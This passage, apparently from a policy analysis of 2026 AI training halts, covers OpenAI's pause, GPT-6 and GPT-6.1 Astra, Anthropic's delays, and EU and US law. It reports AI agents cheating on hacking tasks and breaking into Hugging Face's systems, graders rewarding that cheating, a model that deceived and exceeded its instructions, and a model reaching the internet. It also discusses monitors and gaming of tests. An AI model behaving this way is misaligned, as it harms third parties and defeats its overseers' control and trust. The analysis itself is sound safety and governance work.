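After 19 July, OpenAI imposed a much broader halt, pausing all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

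OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, red-team them and extend its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August but did not give its dates.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs first to study the models' behaviour, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted two days later, "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place", as OpenAI wrote on 1 September. That explanation covers the safeguards but includes no results from the smaller runs, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI had learned about the alignment of the models it was about to train.

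OpenAI published more evidence about whether its safeguards would have prevented the July incident:

- Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- The instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test.
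- Its automatic check on risky actions would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous steps.

These are good reasons to think that OpenAI could stop the same attack if it happened again, but weaker evidence that it could stop a different one. OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors should do well on a replay. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not look like this one.

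The investigation also found a more specific cause. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, that makes an unsolved one about 47 times as likely to come up there as the rest:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

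Agents that could not solve a task kept trying and took greater risks. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating, but carried on attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would also check their method. OpenAI has responded by expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This training is a better basis for a restart than repairing Artifactory was, because it addresses why the agents looked for flaws. It can also be tested by giving a new model impossible tasks and counting how often it stops.

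OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In July, staff with the authority to act lacked information that another team had held for over a month, so better rules on escalating warnings may matter as much as any of the technical repairs.

### Astra, from threshold to release

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so this halt had a separate cause, although OpenAI used many of the same safeguards for both.

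The halt covered only Astra work that fell short of the new security standard. OpenAI moved the paused jobs to better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment work. That order makes sense because pausing safety research delays the evidence needed to lift the halt.

The condition for restarting individual jobs was fairly concrete, because an engineer can check whether a job runs in an isolated environment. The condition for release was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is much harder to check. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient to release it. So the halt ended even though further testing had confirmed the danger, and the argument for release relied entirely on the safeguards.

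OpenAI supported that argument with several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, before any other filters were applied. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets planted in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can detect the behaviour OpenAI was worried about.

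All of this came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company was still running a new round of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient. A stricter approach would have been to finish the red-teaming before deciding.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, so every week of delay left a very expensive product unused.

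Two days before the release, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. It could release the model before resuming those runs because the safeguards were different. OpenAI's tests indicated that the protections around its public products, which were not in place during the July evaluations, would have prevented that month's incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain described high levels of deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was also willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

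OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its Codex programming agent in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. This made its faults more serious. A user can catch a model exceeding its instructions if it asks for approval at every step, but may never find out if it works alone for hours and then gives a false account of what it did.

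OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for misalignment, so the company made this decision by judging test results against its internal standards. The decision shows that those standards can lead OpenAI to stop a finished model close to launch. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. It also did not let outsiders work out how bad the results would have to be for OpenAI to cancel another release.

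The episode also shows that clearing one model proves little about the next. GPT-6 Astra had done especially well at staying within its authorised scope, but its successor fell short there. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra. Whether or not GPT-6.1 came from that run, safeguards that secured the training environment could not guarantee an honest model.

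OpenAI also paused training of its newest model in late September, about a week after the 20 September incident in which a model in training reached the internet. The timing alone doesn't establish that the incident caused the pause. Under OpenAI's training guidelines of 28 September, future runs need a safety case that no senior reviewer vetoes. In August, OpenAI had listed the kinds of evidence it wanted for its largest run but had not asked for a document that someone else could challenge.

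In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, filling the gap left by the cancelled version. How reassuring the release should be depends partly on how OpenAI produced the model.

### Why training a model to pass weakens the test

A developer whose model fails a test can train the model further and test it again. A pass on the second test is weaker evidence than a pass on the first would have been.

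Suppose a test measures whether a model stays within its instructions. A sound model passes 95% of the time, and a model with a tendency to overstep passes 20% of the time. A reviewer starts with no idea which kind this is and gives each a 50% chance. If the model passes at the first attempt, the chance that it is sound rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose the developer adjusts the model after each failure and tries again, up to five times, but the adjustments don't affect the underlying tendency. The chance that an unsound model passes at least once is

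1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

and a sound model almost always will. A reviewer who learns only that the model eventually passed should be about 60% confident that it is sound.

Training on the test itself can make a pass even weaker evidence, because the model may only have learned to recognise this kind of test, or to overstep in ways the grader doesn't notice. If models that overstep and models that don't now both pass every time, the reviewer learns nothing from a pass and the probability stays at 50%.

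The Hugging Face investigation found a related effect in a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. Agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their tasks, and the training reinforced this because the graders rewarded it. OpenAI did not want this behaviour but would not have detected it from the scores alone.

Developers still have to repair known faults, and training is often the only tool they have. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that developers should investigate the mechanisms behind such behaviour, and he wanted "evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests". A developer could provide some of that evidence by withholding some tests from the team that trains the model, or by having outsiders write new ones after training ends. It should also disclose how many versions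 failed before one passed. Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, because once a developer retrains a model in response to a failed test, the result has influenced the training even if nobody on the team has seen the questions.

Some of this caution also applies to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the planted targets. OpenAI does not describe training the model on those targets, but it did train Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, and it built the test around an incident it had studied closely. The score is good evidence that Astra is less prone to this behaviour than Sol, but weaker evidence that it would behave well in a situation nobody had thought to test.

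For GPT-6.2 Astra, passing September's tests would prove little if OpenAI trained the cancelled model until it passed them. It would prove more if OpenAI made a new model with different training, although that model would still need its own safety case.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he argued for slowing down but called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced three delays at Anthropic. The main delay applied to pre-training, so the model did not yet exist. News reports tended to merge the three delays. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both described the main delay as a pause in releasing a model.

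Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

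The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. Its newest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, but Amodei did not make clear whether the pause came before or after them. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

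Anthropic's policy probably did not require the pre-training delay, even though it declared in November that it had met its AI research threshold. Its promise to delay depends on its competitors, and Amodei noted that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", which does not suggest a clear lead. He presented the delay as voluntary.

This halt came earlier in a model's development than any other in 2026. The timing addresses the safety engineers' complaint that work starts too late. There are also no weights yet that could be stolen and no agents that could escape. But evidence for lifting a halt this early is harder to get, because Anthropic cannot test a model it has not trained. It will have to rely on tests of its security and of how well its alignment methods work on existing models.

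How much progress Anthropic lost to the delay is uncertain. If it is improving its models at twice its earlier rate, as METR estimated, six weeks now equal about three months of progress at the old pace. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Customers kept everything they were already using. Investors did not seem worried either. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is a poor measure of how much the delay hurt Anthropic, especially since rumours were circulating that it had made a breakthrough against encryption.

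Some readers of StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong doubted that the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and a third pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers are the best public evidence that it meant to use the time. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by checking what the company had scheduled for November and how it used its chips instead.

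### Four ways to end a halt

Anthropic's pre-training delay has a provisional end date. A date helps staff and customers plan, and lets anyone check whether the company has kept to it. But it doesn't show how long the safety work will take, which may be more or less than six weeks. Axios reported that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made a similar point about OpenAI's August pause, saying that developers should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than adopt a fixed delay.

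Anthropic will start pre-training in January unless it decides that it is dissatisfied and extends the delay, so pre-training would go ahead by default if the evidence were unclear. OpenAI's largest run was on hold until the company had enough evidence to proceed. Like a safety case, that arrangement puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

A halt can also end when a model or a safeguard passes a test. This ties the restart to evidence and gives staff a clear goal, if the developer sets the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise, pressure to launch can lead the developer to accept a disappointing score. The developer also has to avoid training the model on the test, as explained above.

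In a staged restart, the developer resumes a little work at a time and watches for trouble. OpenAI did this with its research workloads, and Anthropic did something similar by giving Mythos to selected partners first. A mistake at an early stage does less damage, and each stage can provide evidence for the next, but only if it is large enough to reveal a problem. If the new safeguards have a flaw that causes a visible breach in one run out of 100, 50 runs have only about a 40% chance of exposing it. Fifty runs without a visible breach are therefore weak evidence that the developer can safely double the work.

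The early stages also have to resemble the later ones to provide evidence about them. Cyber-defence partners seldom try to misuse a model, so months without misuse by them could not show what would happen once attackers had access to Mythos. Small training runs have the same limitation if dangerous behaviour appears only in larger ones.

Because OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, it never had to argue that it had repaired the model well enough to release it. Replacing a model can be the more honest choice when nobody understands the fault, but the fault remains unexplained and the new model may share it. Replacement can also hide repeated attempts. A company that trains several models and releases the first to pass has, in effect, taken the test several times, so the calculation above applies to the whole series.

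### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a halt can work when the manufacturer cannot end it. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but a second crash followed four months later. OpenAI's restart in early July 2026 was a similar mistake, because both organisations had dealt with the immediate problem but had not removed its cause. Having a regulator does not guarantee a prompt halt. The FAA had delegated much of the original safety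 work to Boeing's employees, and several other countries grounded the aircraft before it did.

The process for lifting the grounding was much stricter. In December 2019 the FAA told Boeing that its timetable for returning the aircraft to service was unrealistic. The agency proposed its conditions in August 2020, took public comments, and cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Its final order required new software that compared two sensors and stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly. Before returning each aircraft to service, airlines also had to separate some of its wiring, test its sensors and fly it without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. European regulators cleared the aircraft two months later, after their own review.

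Boeing could not relax the FAA's conditions or declare that it had met them. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under requirements it had set itself, and outsiders learned of the restart four days later. The FAA's conditions were also specific enough for an inspector to check on each aircraft. An outside inspector could also check some of OpenAI's new rules, such as requiring isolated environments and monitoring for every run that uses tools, before each workload resumed.

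Conditions for alignment would be much harder to write. Investigators knew how MCAS had brought down the two aircraft, so the FAA could require changes that removed the fault and then test them. Nobody can yet identify the part of a model that makes it deceptive or show that further training has removed that part. The FAA could also clear one design and expect it to stay much the same for years, whereas OpenAI had a new version of Astra ready for release within weeks. A regulator that took 20 months to review each version would always be examining models that developers had already replaced.

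## What the law requires and who can order a halt

No authority in the European Union or the United States has the power over a frontier model that the FAA had over the 737 MAX, which it could keep grounded until Boeing met the agency's conditions. The EU can order a model off its market once a company has released it there. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to follow policies they wrote themselves. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public use.

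| Regime | Does it require something like a safety case? | Does a capability threshold trigger it? | Must anyone independent review it? | Can an authority stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed the Code: a model report that justifies going ahead | Usually training compute does; developers then set their own risk tiers | Usually, under the Code | Release in the EU, yes; no express power over training |
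| California, SB 53 | No: a published framework and summaries of risk assessments | No: training compute and revenue do; developers set their own thresholds | No | No: civil penalties only |
| New York, RAISE Act | No: much the same as California | No: much the same as California | No | No: civil penalties only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No: much the same as California | No: much the same as California | Yes: a yearly audit from 2028 | No: civil penalties only |
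| US testing framework | Not as far as the public knows | Yes: a classified threshold for cyber capability | Government reviewers, if the developer agrees | No, but the government has used export controls |
| White House Accord | No: internal controls and audits | No | Companies promise an external auditor | No |

### Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the compute threshold or it becomes clear that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

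The developer then has to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted that summer, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but did not change these dates.

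The Act doesn't mention safety cases. The closest thing to one is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

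### The Code's test for acceptable risk

The safety and security chapter requires a company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. The company must consider at least four systemic risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each risk it identifies, it defines measurable tiers, usually levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards weaken.

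Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. This commitment can halt training as well as release. Anthropic is a signatory, but in its own policy it promises to delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors.

However, the company sets the tiers and the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the earlier example, a release had an estimated 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and the tolerance was 1 in 1,000. A company that multiplied its estimate by five for safety would get 1 in 2,000 and release the model, while one that multiplied it by twenty would get 1 in 500 and halt.

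The company explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification and conditions are much the same as the arguments and scope of a safety case, but the Code doesn't require the company to lay out each inference or answer each defeater. The report must also explain who made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

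The report is due before the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The company doesn't need the AI Office to accept either version before it releases the model.

Signatories also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, companies may use the second exception often, though they then have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators test the model, but nobody outside the company has to check the report's whole argument, which is where the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case found most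 of its faults.

### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself. A recital of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lets the Office use independent experts for these evaluations, so a shortage of its own specialists need not prevent an evaluation.

The Commission's strongest power is to act against the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, allows it to ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company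 offers binding.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could therefore face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, although a recall can only affect those versions.

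In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that linked the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to a Claude model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

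Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. The Commission could answer that OpenAI develops its public models on the same systems and has to secure those systems. If that argument fails, the EU's only power to order a halt will not apply before release, when the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

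Even a successful recall would only require the company to stop offering the model in the EU. The company could still use the model in an American data centre, including to train its next model.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the office's model evaluation unit. The earlier estimate was that reviewing safety cases alone would take 48 people, and this unit also has to test models and investigate incidents.

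### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

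The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, how the developer reduces risk, and how it reviews, before release or extensive internal use, whether its safeguards are adequate. The law lets the developer set the thresholds and decide what counts as adequate. When releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far it used outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to use any.

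California's rules cover AI developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU's do. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering stolen weights or loss of control if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. Without such harm, an incident counts only if the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI would have to report a similar incident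 would depend on how lawyers interpret "deceptive techniques".

### Can a state enforce a company's own halting rule?

Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a company that releases a model without a safeguard that its own framework says it will have. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes that in in under eleven minutes, so the fine matters less than the publicity from a lawsuit and the documents it might uncover. The law gives the attorney general no specific power to halt a model.

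The duty also depends on which document the company treats as its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI has also separated its Frontier Governance Framework from the stricter practices under its Preparedness Framework. A promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document is much harder for the state to enforce. However, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while breaking it could still violate the law.

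A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a halting rule, release the model that the rule would have stopped, and publish its reasons afterwards. Vague rules are also harder to enforce. A prosecutor could prove that a company missed a deadline for a test, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards did not "sufficiently" minimise a risk. A law meant to make companies keep their promises therefore gives them a reason to make those promises vague.

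New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, with the same revenue threshold. Developers must register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own policy allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, leaving a law that enforces the developer's own framework.

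Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The audit makes it the best of the three at holding a company to its own rule, because an auditor can ask for decision records that a prosecutor would have to sue to get. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may not assess whether the framework is any good. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this criticism of a similar audit that OpenAI proposed for federal law. An annual audit will also usually come after the releases it examines.

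### The federal testing framework

A US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a way for the government to test the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's cyber capability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

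This is the only regime in the table triggered directly by a measured dangerous capability. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified too. Officials finished the framework built around the threshold on time in August but chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers.

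The press has reported some of the framework's contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit versions that are nearly ready to launch. The framework appears to exclude models with published weights, even though their release is irreversible.

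During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access for the developer's own staff. This would amount to a short halt, since it could delay internal deployment as well as release for up to 30 days. The review would come after training, so it could not have prevented a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

None of this legally binds a developer. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

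### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its statutory power to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the step as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible model of the two. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the controls went further, effectively taking both models off the market until Anthropic and the government had strengthened the models' security.

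Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, instead of the open launch it had planned. The full launch followed on 9 July, after officials approved it, a delay of 13 days.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the programme voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what could happen to one that refused. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, in remarks quoted by Nolan. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the administration stressed the framework was voluntary but had published none of its procedures, standards or definitions.

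The critics are right that the government can halt a release, but "licensing" is a less accurate word for this power. An applicant for a licence knows what it has to show, gets a decision with reasons and can usually appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and nobody has said that either company had to submit anything like a safety case. The next company with a powerful model has to guess whether officials will object. This uncertainty may make the company more cautious, but it may also lead it to work on good relations with officials instead of on better evidence.

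### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
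- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump posted the accord online. It covers training, which the testing framework does not, and it asks for outside review that neither California nor New York requires. It includes no capability threshold, no standard for acceptable risk and no commitment to stop. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board committee, and the company could keep training while it fixed the fault.

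The accord creates no legal duty either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The text allows for the measures to be written into law later. Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord required little new of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators and board oversight. If anyone checks compliance, it may matter more for xAI and Meta, which have published less about such arrangements.

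### How a licensing regime differs

Under a licensing regime, such as Britain's for offshore oil, work may not start until the regulator has accepted the safety case. An AI developer, by contrast, can carry on without waiting for the AI Office to act on its model report, or for California's attorney general or the NSA to act.

This changes who suffers when a regulator has too few staff. A licensing authority with 36 evaluators would probably hold up many harmless models, and companies would press it to hire more. At the AI Office, the same shortage leaves some models unexamined, which suits developers and is hard for the public to notice.

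It also changes who has to prove what. The EU's Code asks a signatory to justify going ahead, but if the AI Office disagrees, the Office has to make its own case before it can order the company to reduce a risk. The developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does, so it may be able to avoid a recall with evidence that would not have been enough to get a licence.

A recall works best on a product that people can stop using, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. It works badly for weights that someone has already copied, or for a model that causes harm on the day it first gets internet access. In those cases, the authority would have to act before the release or training run, and none of the regimes in the table gives it clear power to do so.

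### Antitrust law and joint halts

If no authority will order every developer to stop, the developers could agree to stop together. That would answer Anthropic's objection that a company pausing alone lets a careless rival take the lead. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to produce less or to release products later are classic examples.

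On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the merged company that develops Grok) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis each responded in favour.

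The plaintiffs object to private companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer also argues that self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI, so the suit is partly about who should decide how fast AI is developed.

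The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Competitors who notice each other's behaviour and act alike haven't necessarily made one, and four executives praising an idea on the same day is weak evidence that they committed to anything specific. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had then delayed similar models for similar periods, but OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November.

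If there were an agreement, safety might not be much of a defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a professional body that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended a joint halt by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. It could try to distinguish the case by pointing to a specific hazard and a short halt with clear conditions, but it might still lose.

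Joint safety standards carry less antitrust risk than a joint halt. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition, especially if the process is open and companies remain free to decide what to build. Four developers could probably legally agree on how to test for sandbagging, or share news of a jailbreak. Agreeing not to train a larger model before March would be far riskier. A standard that every company must meet before training falls between the two, because it could have the same effect as a joint halt if no company can meet it yet.

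Amodei anticipated this problem in the September essay, where he asked the government to help arrange safety talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both positions make sense for different activities, since companies can strengthen their own safeguards without a waiver but would take a serious risk by agreeing on dates without one.

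A waiver from the administration would also give the companies only limited protection. The Justice Department can say that it won't sue over a particular plan, but that doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Only Congress can reliably remove that threat. Eleven days after the lawsuit, the six companies agreed in the White House Accord to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature on the Accord is useful evidence that the meetings have a public purpose, but it doesn't make them immune from such suits.

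The law can punish companies far more for halting together than for failing to halt. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a three-month joint halt cut the value of the service by 5%. Their loss would be $30 million, or $90 million once tripled. Under SB 53, a developer that broke its own promise to halt would owe at most $1 million for the violation.

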